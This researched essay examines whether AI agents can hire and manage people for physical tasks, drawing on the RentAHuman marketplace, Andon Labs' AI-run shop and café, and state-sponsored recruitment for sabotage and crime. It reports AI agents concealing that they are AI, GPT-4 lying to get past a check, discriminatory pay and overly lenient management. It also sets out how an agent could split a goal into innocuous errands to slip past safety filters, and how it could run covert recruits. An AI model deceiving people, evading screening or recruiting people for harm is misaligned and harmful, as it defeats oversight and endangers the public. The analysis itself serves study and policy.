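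Others had similar trouble. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* found that within a week, job seekers had filled the board where agents were meant to post tasks. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reported that a $40 offer to collect a package had drawn 30 applicants, but nobody had completed the task. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, relays an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit that disputed whether bots had hired anyone.

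By March, Tani had told reporters that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Nobody has independently confirmed that figure. It may be consistent with the few hundred hires Mehta and Deshkumar counted, because agents can also book people without a public listing.

The best later evidence comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which covers 980 RentAHuman listings collected on 31 May. More than half had already been canceled. Removing advertisements and offers of service left 779 real tasks, almost half of which required some physical action. The site labeled the client as an agent or bot in only 72 of these tasks, which were posted under just 20 names. This share is not comparable with February's 32.7 percent, because it relies on labels that users or the platform supply, while the February figure is based on how each listing reached the site.

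The market had no serious rival. YeckehZaare found one task on a similar site, Human Pages, and none on another, GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open tasks and GoHireHumans had four.

RentAHuman is still operating, but its growth has slowed sharply. It had about 590,000 registered workers in March. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), written by a lawyer who signed up, gave the platform's July figure as 776,000, and in late 2026 RentAHuman claims over 787,000 profiles. A profile shows only that someone once filled in a form. The tasks are still usually brief, as iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reported in October.

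*RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, lists a team of three and describes jobs such as recording household chores to train robots, along with an experimental laundromat managed by AI. Liteplo claims there that the site had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The only subscription Becher mentions is $9.99 a month for a verified account, and clients pay no subscription. If the revenue came from verified accounts, the site may at first have earned more from people hoping to work for AI agents than from the agents.

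These reports are at most weak evidence against the idea that software can hire people, because the site was a few weeks old when most of the reporters tried it, and few agents had both money and a reason to spend it on errands. They are better evidence that a program needs more than a supply of willing workers, since the package stayed at the post office even though thirty people wanted to fetch it.

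### Checking work from a distance

A client who cannot visit the site sees only what the worker sends. A photo of a locked gate may be a week old, show a different gate, or come from an image generator. YeckehZaare found that clients asked for a photo in 37.1 percent of the tasks, a video in 26.6 percent, and evidence of where the worker had been in only 10.7 percent. Listings with agent or bot labels were more likely than those with human labels to include a request for physical action (75.0 against 44.7 percent) but less likely to include one for proof of location (2.8 against 11.7 percent). The agent listings were posted under so few names that these differences may not hold elsewhere.

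A little arithmetic shows how much checking a client needs. Suppose a task pays w dollars and doing it properly costs the worker c dollars in time and travel. Faking the proof costs only f dollars, but the client catches a fake with probability p and then doesn't pay. An honest worker ends up with w − c. A cheat can expect (1 − p)w − f. Honesty therefore pays better only if

p > (c − f)/w

If a task pays $25 and costs the worker $15 to do or $1 to fake, faking it saves $14 but risks the $25 fee. The client therefore has to catch more than 56 percent of fakes to make honest work the better choice. If the client pays $100 for the same task, the threshold falls to 14 percent. It is also 14 percent at the $25 fee if a worker who is caught loses future jobs worth $75 to them, because the worker then risks $100 in total. Many people would do the job honestly anyway, but a client that hires each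 stranger only once has no future work to withhold from those who wouldn't.

A program could hire a second person to check on the first. This doubles the price, and the second person can also report that everything is fine without leaving home. Comparing reports from several people who don't know one another works better, particularly for simple facts. If three strangers separately call the library and report the same opening hours, the hours are probably right.

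Ongoing work and work whose quality isn't visible are much harder to check. A photo taken at midnight is poor evidence that a guard was still at the door at 4 a.m. A photo of a repaired pump may look the same whether or not someone tightened the bolts. Cameras and sensors would help, but somebody has to install them in the right place, and the program has to check that work too.

Zhu and Cai, whose review covers the RentAHuman studies, also think that other researchers should replicate the findings about the site before anyone relies on them, and that clients need ways to authenticate what workers send them. Better AI should help with part of that authentication, since a capable model can spot a shadow that falls the wrong way or ask for a photo that would be hard to prepare in advance. But AI also helps workers make convincing fakes, and even a perfect check of a photo can verify only what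 is in the frame.

### Trust between strangers

The worker also has to trust the client to pay for the errand, and if the client is a program that doesn't pay, the worker can't visit its office or take it to court. Escrow reduces this risk, but somebody still has to decide when the worker has earned the money. If the client decides, it can withhold payment by not responding, but if payment is automatic, the worker can send a poor photo and wait for the money.

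Airtasker's *Terms and Conditions* have included each of these solutions in different versions. In one version, if the client does not release the money within 30 days and neither side raises a dispute, the marketplace cancels the task and returns most of the money to the client as credit. In the January 2025 version, the worker gets paid unless the client objects within 10 days. The longer deadline and the refund protect a client that is slow to check, while the 10-day deadline favors an attentive one. A program that runs continuously would have little trouble meeting the 10-day deadline, as long as it could tell good work from bad.

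Marketplaces leave much of the rest to the two parties. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any control over the quality, timing or legality of tasks. ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Tasker Vetting and Qualification* (2026), a summary of a change Taskrabbit made in April 2026, warns that labels such as "vetted" mean only that a worker completed a registration step, so clients have to do their own research. A homeowner can meet a plumber and watch him work, but a program has to rely on reviews and documents, which are easy to forge.

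Even human employers struggle to identify real applicants when they recruit online. The Markup (2026), an American newsroom that reports on technology, advertised a job and received a large number of applications from people who were probably not real. One claimed to have worked for a company whose web address did not work, and said that confidentiality agreements prevented him from discussing his earlier journalism. The newsroom removed its advertisement from three large job sites in less than a day and looked for candidates through its own outreach, after which far fewer such applications arrived. A new AI client would have fewer contacts to recruit through, but it could interview hundreds of applicants at once without tiring.

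A program can build trust by paying promptly and keeping the same name. Once it has fifty good reviews, workers may care very little whether it is human. The account that posted 20 tasks under three names gave up this advantage. But a reputation takes time to earn, and the program loses it if the marketplace closes its account.

### Licenses, signatures and screening

Many tasks require legal authority as well as physical ability. In most places, only a licensed electrician may connect a building to the grid, and only a pharmacist may dispense certain drugs. A program can hire these people, but they could lose their licenses and often have a legal duty to know who the customer is. So they are the workers least likely to accept a strange job from an anonymous client, and a higher fee may only make them more suspicious.

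A worker can sign a lease on a client's behalf only if the client can authorize it, and a program cannot because it is not a legal person. The worker could sign in their own name, but the lease would then be theirs. The package that nobody collected may have involved the same problem. Post offices normally hand over registered mail only to the addressee or someone the addressee has authorized, so the 30 applicants would have needed written authorization. A company with human directors could provide it, if the company was willing to act for the program.

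Ordinary marketplaces mostly assume that the client is an adult who can make a contract. An AI agent can use such a site through its owner's account, and many owners will let it book a cleaner. An agent without an owner would have to borrow someone's account or lie, as GPT-4 did, and the marketplace can close the account when it finds out. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bars tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others, whoever posts them. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the company to suspend accounts for misuse, and the site stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. Y Combinator's *Humwork* describes a newer service on which agents can consult verified human experts online, but the experts don't run errands.

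RentAHuman is made for AI clients, but it has its own restrictions. When the lawyer who wrote for JURIST registered from Iran, the site told him that tasks were not available in his country. He also found that it settled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, although in its first weeks it had paid workers in cryptocurrency. If it now relies mainly on banks, a program that holds only cryptocurrency still needs a person or company with a bank account.

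### Splitting a project into pieces

Listings are screened one at a time, and workers also consider each job separately. A project that people would refuse to join as a whole may therefore consist of tasks they would readily accept. The lawyer in JURIST worries that an agent could divide a goal into many small errands for different people, none of whom would see the purpose, and could do so far faster than a human organizer.

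Large numbers of people can work on something without knowing what it is. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium for the first atomic bomb. Most of them learned what they had been making when the news of Hiroshima came out. But the US Army had built a closed town to keep them in and everyone else out. It also had scientists and supervisors who knew how the work fitted together, and guards for the enriched uranium. The secrecy required a bigger organization, because people who don't know the purpose of their work need more instruction and supervision.

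Workers who don't know the purpose of a task also make worse decisions. A courier who thinks a box of medicine contains books won't know to keep it out of the sun. When a client hides the purpose, workers can't tell when their instructions are wrong, so the client has to foresee every problem itself, in a place it has never seen.

Splitting a task is most effective when the pieces are information. If a hundred people each report one fact, software can easily combine the facts without anyone having to see the result. A program could learn a great deal about a neighborhood or a company this way. Zhu and Cai therefore argue that safety filters should check combinations of harmless-looking steps as well as single steps. The marketplace is well placed to do this because it can see all the tasks from one account, even when no worker can. It will be hard to do well, because an honest market researcher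 also asks a hundred people for one fact each, and because a client can spread its tasks over several marketplaces.

Someone has to bring the physical parts to one place and fit them together, and parts made by strangers to written instructions often don't fit. Suppose a project has 20 parts and each worker gets a part right 90 percent of the time. If the program can tell which parts are bad, it orders those again and needs about 22 orders on average. Otherwise, the chance that all 20 are good is 12 percent (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The failures may not show until somebody tries to put the parts together, and that person then has to work out which parts are bad.

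The finished object also has to be kept in a space that someone owns or rents, and it can rust, burn or be stolen. A program could rent a storage unit through a helper and pay for an alarm, but someone has to drive there when the alarm goes off. Anything that has to keep running, such as a machine or a clinic, needs people who come back every day and learn how it works. Hiring people for single tasks is a poor way to provide that, because each new worker has to start from the beginning.

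There is little reason to split up a harmless project this way. A program with money and a lawful purpose would do better to hire a contractor, who already has licensed staff, insurance and a locked yard, and will take responsibility for making the parts fit. Hiding the purpose of the work makes sense mainly when a contractor who understood the whole job would refuse it. In that case, the person who assembles the pieces is most likely to find out what they are for. Whoever has the key to the storage unit can keep what is inside, demand more money for it or call the police, and the program cannot go there to stop them.

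## Managing people over time

A clinic or a guarded building needs long-term staff, which a program cannot get by paying people for one-off errands. People who keep coming back learn which supplier delivers late and which alarm goes off for no reason, and they cover for colleagues who are ill. When something unexpected happens, enough of them deal with it and stay in the job.

Companies get physical competence mostly by employing people. In 2026 a few AI agents began to manage employees too, so there is now some evidence about how well AI agents do it.

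### Why companies employ people

No agreement covers every case, and economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts. A guard's contract can specify the door and the hours, but probably not what to do when a pipe bursts at 3 a.m. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1951 that employment deals with this by leaving the tasks open. In return for a wage, the employee agrees to follow instructions that the employer will choose later, within certain limits. Someone who sells single tasks has made no such promise and can set a new price for dealing with the burst pipe.

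Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out belongs to whoever owns the asset. If the guard and his client disagree about letting a plumber in, the owner or leaseholder of the building decides. Since a program is not a legal person, that right will belong to a human or company.

Employment also brings back the principal-agent problem, because a guard paid by the week can sleep through a night shift. A worker who cares only about money shirks when the gain exceeds the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss. Suppose a night's sleep is worth $40 to the guard and his employer has a 10 percent chance of catching him. If he would lose only that night's pay of $200, the expected loss is $20, and he sleeps. If he would instead lose the job, which pays $60 a week more than he could earn elsewhere and which he expects to keep for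 another 50 weeks, he would lose $3,000. The expected loss is then $300, and he stays awake. The employer could check much less often, since any chance of catching him above about 1.3 percent would be enough.

This works only if the employer acts on what it finds. If the employer catches the guard every time but dismisses him for only one lapse in 100, his expected loss from each lapse is $30, and he goes back to sleep. The guard must also expect the job to last. If he hears that a bank is about to freeze his employer's account and expects only two more weeks of work, the job is worth just $120 more to him than the alternative. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, his expected loss is $12. An employer therefore has less control over its workers just when somebody is trying to shut it down.

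Many guards would stay awake anyway, out of pride or because they like the people they work with. An AI employer could benefit from this too, but it would have to earn some of that goodwill without meeting anyone.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market on 1 April 2026 and put Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Rent for the full term comes to $270,000, which is more than Luna's budget, so the landlord was relying on Andon Labs to pay it.

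Luna chose the shop's stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian digest of a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. News Anyway adds that it signed the shop up for trash collection and arranged for a security company to install an alarm. Andon Labs assigned an employee, Leah Stamm, as Luna's main human contact, and a separate monitoring system alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks its rules.

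To find staff, the agent, Luna, advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. The advertisements did not mention that the manager was an AI. Luna said that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants", according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. When one applicant said she could not see a face, Luna told her it was an AI.

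Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs on guaranteed pay. A part-time worker later told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had been there from the start and that the agent had hired three people by the summer. The magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below a man's. That could expose Andon Labs, as the legal employer, to a claim.

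In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. In September, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that the shop had taken in about $20,000 in five months, or roughly $130 a day. The balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

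The true loss is probably larger than the missing $39,000. Once revenue is included, about $59,000 appears to have left the account. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, etailment puts the cost of running the AI at about $20,000, and two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage would cost about $33,000. Those expenses total about $90,000 before buying any stock. Andon Labs presumably paid some of these bills from other money. Without that help, Luna would have been close to broke by September, with two and a half years left on the lease.

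The shop's losses are weaker evidence about AI managers than they seem, because Andon Labs never expected it to make money and most new shops in expensive districts struggle. The prices are stronger evidence, since Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

### The worker who was late for 17 shifts

Before its staff started, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The handbook then dropped out of the agent's working memory.

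One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of these cases and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized a report by The Decoder. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes how the worker also went on a snack run with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval. Luna replied "STOP" when the worker later announced another trip that would leave the shop unattended.

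Luna knew about the worker's lateness, but the worker faced no consequences. Like the guard whose employer almost never dismisses anyone despite catching everything, this worker had little to fear.

Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna found the handbook and proposed only a warning. A staff member then pointed out that the worker had already received a written warning. After reviewing the full record, Luna recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had advised dismissing the worker in conversation, which meant that a human had to do it.

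Andon Labs announced on 14 August that this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a person. How much of the decision was the AI's is debatable. The LobsterBlog newsletter post *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) claims that the staff member had made clear that the company wanted the dismissal. TechFeed reports that the staff member had corrected a fact, which would have been a much weaker influence. The Next Web writes that Luna had been issuing warnings for months, which conflicts with Andon Labs' earlier report that its two AI managers forgave 27 late arrivals without a single warning. All the accounts agree that people started the review.

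Andon Labs then replayed the decision with seven models, running each three times. Four models recommended dismissal every time, GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the more capable ones tended to be more consistent. GPT-4o, an older model that the company tested separately, chose dismissal in 20 percent of its runs. Three runs are weak evidence about any single model, since one that recommends dismissal 80 percent of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). The replay also seems to have begun with the question already raised. If so, it is evidence that good models can judge such a case, but not that they would have raised the question themselves.

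Luna did worse at choosing a replacement. The candidate had missed the first interview and changed jobs often, but Luna counted the job changes as broad experience. All 21 replays across the models also recommended hiring this person. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed worker's behavior, the model asked to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway. It then recommended hiring again, as did 17 of the 21 replays. The company finally insisted on at least one reference, and the candidate did not get the job.

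The models disagreed about whom to fire, and the stronger ones did better, but they all made the same mistake about whom to hire. The hiring result is therefore more worrying for anyone who expects newer models to manage well.

### A café, some vending machines and a party in a park

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

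An incomplete contract requires people to notice senseless instructions and object, and the baristas did. They also displayed Mona's stranger purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Few employees would mock a human boss that openly in the first month.

Mona was as lenient as Luna, although its model came from a different company. Between them the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off. Seven of these came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed, according to LobsterBlog.

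Andon Labs began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents made the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs staff to restock them. In Project Vend, the company's partnership with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800 over about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a day or so it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

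The second phase used newer models, gave Claudius inventory tools and a customer database, and expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic reported that the agent was still naive about contracts and impostors. A manager that impostors can easily fool will not control its staff for long. When an employee told Claudius about shoplifting, it offered them a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal journalists, who had their own machine, used forged board documents to convince the agents running it that they had to give everything away.

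AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gave four agents computers and a harder task than running a shop: to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents had no staff and could not offer wages. They spent hours on a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, but on 18 June 2025 they got 23 people to a park in San Francisco for a reading. A human volunteer ran the event there. Much of the audience probably came because AI systems had invited them, an attraction that will fade as such invitations become common. The event was also a single pleasant evening that did not require anyone to return.

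### What better models could fix

Some of these failures look like ordinary software problems. Others come from having no body or legal standing, and a smarter model would have them too.

| What went wrong | What would have helped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed everyone to ask for someone to come in | Better memory, or a calendar | The Next Web |
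| It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale | Better judgment | The Next Web |
| It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront | More care with web forms | The Next Web |
| It went offline in June, and the worker on duty had no authority to take a customer's money | A backup system, and more trust in the staff | The Next Web |
| It approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California law | Legal knowledge, though the liability stays with the employer | TechFeed |
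| A worker promised to be half an hour late, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late | Someone nearby with a key | News Anyway |
| The dismissal needed people to approve it and carry it out | An employer with legal standing | The Next Web |

Memory should be the easiest problem to fix. An ordinary payroll program can count late arrivals and send a reminder after the third, and Luna could use one. A timer could also have triggered the question that started the review. A complete record would have included the earlier warning, which a timer could not have supplied.

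Leniency toward staff may take longer to fix. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a newer model, the shop opened 91 minutes late and Luna logged the episode as "no issue". Developers train these models to be agreeable to the people they talk to, and an AI manager talks mostly to its staff. LobsterBlog reports that after approving the seven-day week, Luna wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer". Different training could change this. Petersson mentions tests in which more ruthless models earned more, and he told the magazine Inc., in an article The Star reprinted, that developers are increasingly pushing their models in that direction.

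Physical presence is harder for an AI manager to provide. A human manager who gets no answer from a late worker can drive over and unlock the door, whereas Luna had to wait. It could have paid a neighbor to keep a spare key or scheduled two people for every shift, but double staffing would have roughly doubled the wage bill of a shop that earned $130 a day. Luna cost $20,000 over five months, far less than a human manager's salary would have been, so a busier shop with an AI manager could afford the second worker.

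An AI manager also doesn't always need legal standing of its own. A supermarket branch manager doesn't sign the lease, and the staff's contracts are with the chain. A company that puts an AI in that position provides everything Andon Labs provided for Luna, and the arrangement can last as long as the company is content with it. An AI with no company behind it has no legal standing, so it can't sign a lease, put anyone on a payroll or answer a claim for unpaid overtime. It would need a human proxy to do all of that, and the staff would soon realize that the proxy had the real power to fire them.

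### Who the workers were working for

Andon Labs wrote in its blog post about the shop's launch that nobody's livelihood depended "on an AI's judgment alone", according to Fortune. Its workers would receive their wages even if Luna failed to pay them, and they could complain to a person. This was the decent way to run the trial, but it left untested whether people would keep working for an AI if no human guaranteed their wages or heard their complaints.

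The protection could have biased the results in either direction. Workers who know that a human company guarantees their pay have less reason to worry about what the manager thinks of them, so they might have been more punctual for an AI that really controlled their wages. But the workers probably accepted the job partly because a real company backed it. Some of the 20 people Luna interviewed might have declined an offer from an anonymous program, and those who accepted might have wanted to be paid daily and in advance.

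The few comments from staff suggest indifference more than loyalty or fear. The worker who spoke to Pirate Wires called the job the easiest he had ever had and his boss "a damn near non-entity". He had found the dismissed colleague strange to work with and was more concerned that the shop was losing money. Ynetnews writes that employees found working for an AI "nauseating", but does not name anyone who said so.

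No published account describes Luna and Andon Labs giving a worker opposite orders. If they did, the worker would have strong reason to obey Andon Labs, because its name is on the payslip.

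## Recruiting people for illegal acts at a distance

Luna's staff had a real company behind their manager. An AI system recruiting someone to commit a crime can't offer that, and neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Governments and criminals have the same problem when they hire strangers online and never meet them. Their record with these recruits is the closest evidence on whether an AI system could pay people to commit illegal physical acts.

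### Sabotage in Europe

Since 2022, European governments have blamed Russian intelligence services for a campaign of arson, vandalism and attacks on railways in countries that support Ukraine. Russia denies it. Most of the attackers are not spies. Researchers call them "disposable agents", because Russia loses little when police arrest one.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, tracks these cases with the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was their most important motive. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London keeps a separate count of Russian sabotage operations in Europe, which almost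 quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026).

An earlier edition of the ICCT count listed 110 incidents up to July 2025. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the perpetrators carried out 89 of them and the authorities foiled the other 21, a success rate of 81 percent if success means only that the attack took place. Court records give a better idea of what the sponsors got from the attacks.

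In March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The judge put the damage at about £1.3 million in the sentencing remarks (Central Criminal Court, *Rex v Dylan Earl and others*, 2025). The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had commissioned the fire through Dylan Earl, a young English drug dealer, so no Russian had to enter the country.

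The sponsors still criticized the arson as clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. LBC reports that the men who lit the fire never received the money they expected. Earl's contact then insisted on approving the next fire in advance. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the first fire, before there could be another in London. They also stopped plots to attack two businesses there and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident. Earl received 17 years in prison and his main helper 12, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*. Another man, who had agreed to help with the second job, told police that he had only been misleading Earl to get a refund on some bad drugs. The judge found that he had encouraged Earl and hoped to profit, but Earl had no good way of knowing whether the man really intended to help.

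In Lithuania, the sponsors of an arson plot lost another agent when they sent her to check the work. In September 2024 two men went to burn down a company that held radio equipment for Ukraine, saw a police car and fled to Latvia, where police arrested them. Five days later a second pair lit a fire at the company. It did little damage, but they left the country believing they had succeeded. The next day a woman arrived from Russia to inspect the result, and Lithuanian police arrested her before she could leave. RTVE's *De Telegram al sabotaje* (2026) reports that six people are now on trial over the two attempts.

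The sponsors had good reason to send an inspector, because a recruit can fake proof that he did the job. Kurir's *TAJNI RAT RUSIJE U EVROPI*, an article in a Serbian tabloid, describes a man in Poland who told investigators that he had lost his nerve and planned to send his client a photo of a building in Germany that had burned down earlier. Police arrested him before he left Poland, with fire-setting materials in his bag, so he had an obvious motive to deny that he meant to start a fire. Whether or not his account was true, a client on RentAHuman faces the same risk of being sent false proof.

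### Quality, and the people who got away

Charlie Edwards and Nate Seidenstein of IISS think the poor quality of recruits is the main difficulty for the Russian services. In *The scale of Russian sabotage operations against Europe's critical infrastructure*, they write that hiring online gave Russia reach and volume, but the recruits often lack training or equipment, so police detect them or the attack fails. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, similarly finds that Russia's local recruits in Ukraine carry out "largely symbolic rather than meaningful operations".

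The most dangerous recent attack involved people with more experience. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the broken section. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus* reports that the suspects had long worked with Russian intelligence, and that one already had a conviction for sabotage in Ukraine. They escaped to Belarus, a Russian ally.

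The suspects in a 2026 drone attack in Leipzig, which Germany blames on Russia, may also escape arrest. *Germany attacked by Russian saboteurs, Russia consulate shuts down* (2026), from the little-known outlet YAC News, reports that investigators had identified two suspects, were looking for at least four, and doubted that they would arrest any of them.

The published cases make recruits look less competent than they are, because researchers learn most about the people police catch. ICCT notes that German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was responsible, while its own dataset has only 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Some of the 320 probably had nothing to do with Russia, but there could still be many competent saboteurs whom nobody has written about.

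A conviction may also do little to deter the next recruit. *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot* (Simsek, 2026) reports that a court in Stuttgart sentenced one man to 15 months in August 2026 for preparing arson attacks on parcel routes and acquitted two others. Earl's 17-year sentence may frighten people more, but *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that light penalties for minor acts weaken deterrence among people who take part for profit.

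Whether the campaign works depends on what Russia wants from it. Kinga Redlowska, in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), argues that even failed attacks help Russia because they create fear and take up security services' time. A sponsor with those aims can tolerate many failures. But Edwards and Seidenstein conclude that Russia has so far failed in its larger aim of destabilizing European governments and undermining their support for Ukraine. If a sponsor needs to destroy a particular building or change a particular decision, successes elsewhere don't make up for failing at that task.

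### North Korean programmers and their American hosts

North Korea's remote workers resemble an AI system more closely than saboteurs do, because their own work is entirely digital. Thousands of North Korean programmers hold jobs at foreign companies under false or borrowed identities. In 2024 a United Nations panel put their earnings at $250 million to $600 million a year. The Bybit theft brought in more than these workers earn in two years, but wages arrive as ordinary money and attract less attention.

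These programmers have the skill to do the jobs, but many American employers expect their equipment to stay in the United States, so someone there has to keep it in a house and leave it running. Christina Chapman did this in Arizona for about three years. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme she took part in earned more than $17 million from 309 companies. Agents searched her home in October 2023 and took more than 90 laptops. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

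A search of one house could therefore interrupt dozens of jobs, and North Korea could not end its dependence on hosts by training more or better programmers. The Justice Department announced in June 2025 that agents had searched 29 known or suspected sites of this kind in 16 states and seized about 200 computers.

But North Korea could find more hosts, and the scheme continued. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had unknowingly employed these workers in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as the year before. Better detection probably explains some of the increase. Google's threat researchers reported in April 2025 that the workers were seeking more jobs in Europe, and that more of those who lost their jobs were threatening to publish their employers' data. The researchers linked both changes to pressure from American law enforcement. The prosecutions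 seem to have made the scheme more expensive and less stable without ending it.

Chapman's three years of work are the best evidence here that a distant sponsor can buy a service that lasts. But her work had unusual advantages. It took little skill, happened inside her own home, and resembled an odd but harmless side job. The programmers could also check it without extra effort, because they noticed at once when a laptop went offline. Guarding a building or running a workshop has none of these advantages.

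An AI system could do the programming too, and it would keep all of the wages. But it would also need hosts, and it would not have North Korea's middlemen to help replace those it lost.

### Paying for murders that never happen

Anonymous websites have offered contract killings for more than a decade, and researchers have found nearly all of them to be frauds. Chris Monteiro, a British computer specialist, gained access to customers' orders on one network of these sites. He and the journalist Carl Miller, who told the story in the podcast *Kill List* (2024), passed about 175 orders to police in several countries. They found no sign that the sites had ever sent a killer, but their warnings led to more than 30 arrests and 28 convictions, mostly of customers.

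The customers could easily see that the intended victim was still alive, but they had already paid and had nobody to complain to. A seller paid in advance has nothing to gain by committing the murder. If the customer withheld the money until afterwards, a real killer would have to trust an anonymous client to pay for a crime that neither could mention in court.

More money doesn't solve this. Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, the best-known illegal online market of its time, and had a fortune in bitcoin. American prosecutors said that in 2013 he paid $730,000 for six killings, but they found no evidence that anyone had died. In the first case, a federal agent posed as the killer and sent him a staged photograph. No jury convicted Ulbricht of ordering a murder, though the judge who sentenced him for running the market found that he had ordered one. He had more digital wealth and skill than almost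 any other customer of this kind, yet he seems to have received only false reports.

Another customer, Stephen Allwine of Minnesota, paid one of the sites thousands of dollars in 2016 to have his wife killed. Nothing happened, and several months later he murdered her himself, which a system without physical competence could not have done.

People do buy killings from organized gangs. Swedish gangs have used teenagers they found online to carry out shootings and bombings, and a task force led by the European police agency Europol arrested 193 people in its first six months in 2025. Unlike a website, a gang has members nearby who can punish a recruit who takes the money and disappears. A program could hire the gang instead of the recruit, but the gang could then break its promise with little to fear from the program.

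### What the sponsors had

Sponsors do get some repeated and organized work out of people they recruit cheaply. Schuurman (2025), in *Russia’s disposable agents*, examined 127 recruits and found that Russia reused them "quite frequently". One Moldovan in Estonia burned a shop and then a restaurant before police caught him in Italy. Schuurman also found that the networks had a hierarchy, with members who apparently knew only their own part.

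But Russian officers ran those networks. Schuurman thinks even they were careless about security, which made it harder for Russia to deny involvement. Like North Korea's hackers, the officers had safe territory, and they could reward or punish people who knew whom they were working for.

An AI system lacks all these advantages, though the last may matter less than it seems. ICCT reports that young recruits often did not know who the real client was, so an AI that passed for a human client would have been no less familiar to them. An AI could also supervise thousands of recruits at once, more patiently than a tired officer, and would not need a safe country as long as its servers stayed hidden.

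More recruits also mean more witnesses. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of leading the police to an operation. With 20 recruits, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The 5 percent is a guess, and the calculation treats the recruits as independent, which they often aren't. About 90 percent of the perpetrators in the ICCT dataset acted with somebody else, so one arrest often exposes several people. In London, the men who lit the fire could identify one another, and their phones held messages about the others involved.

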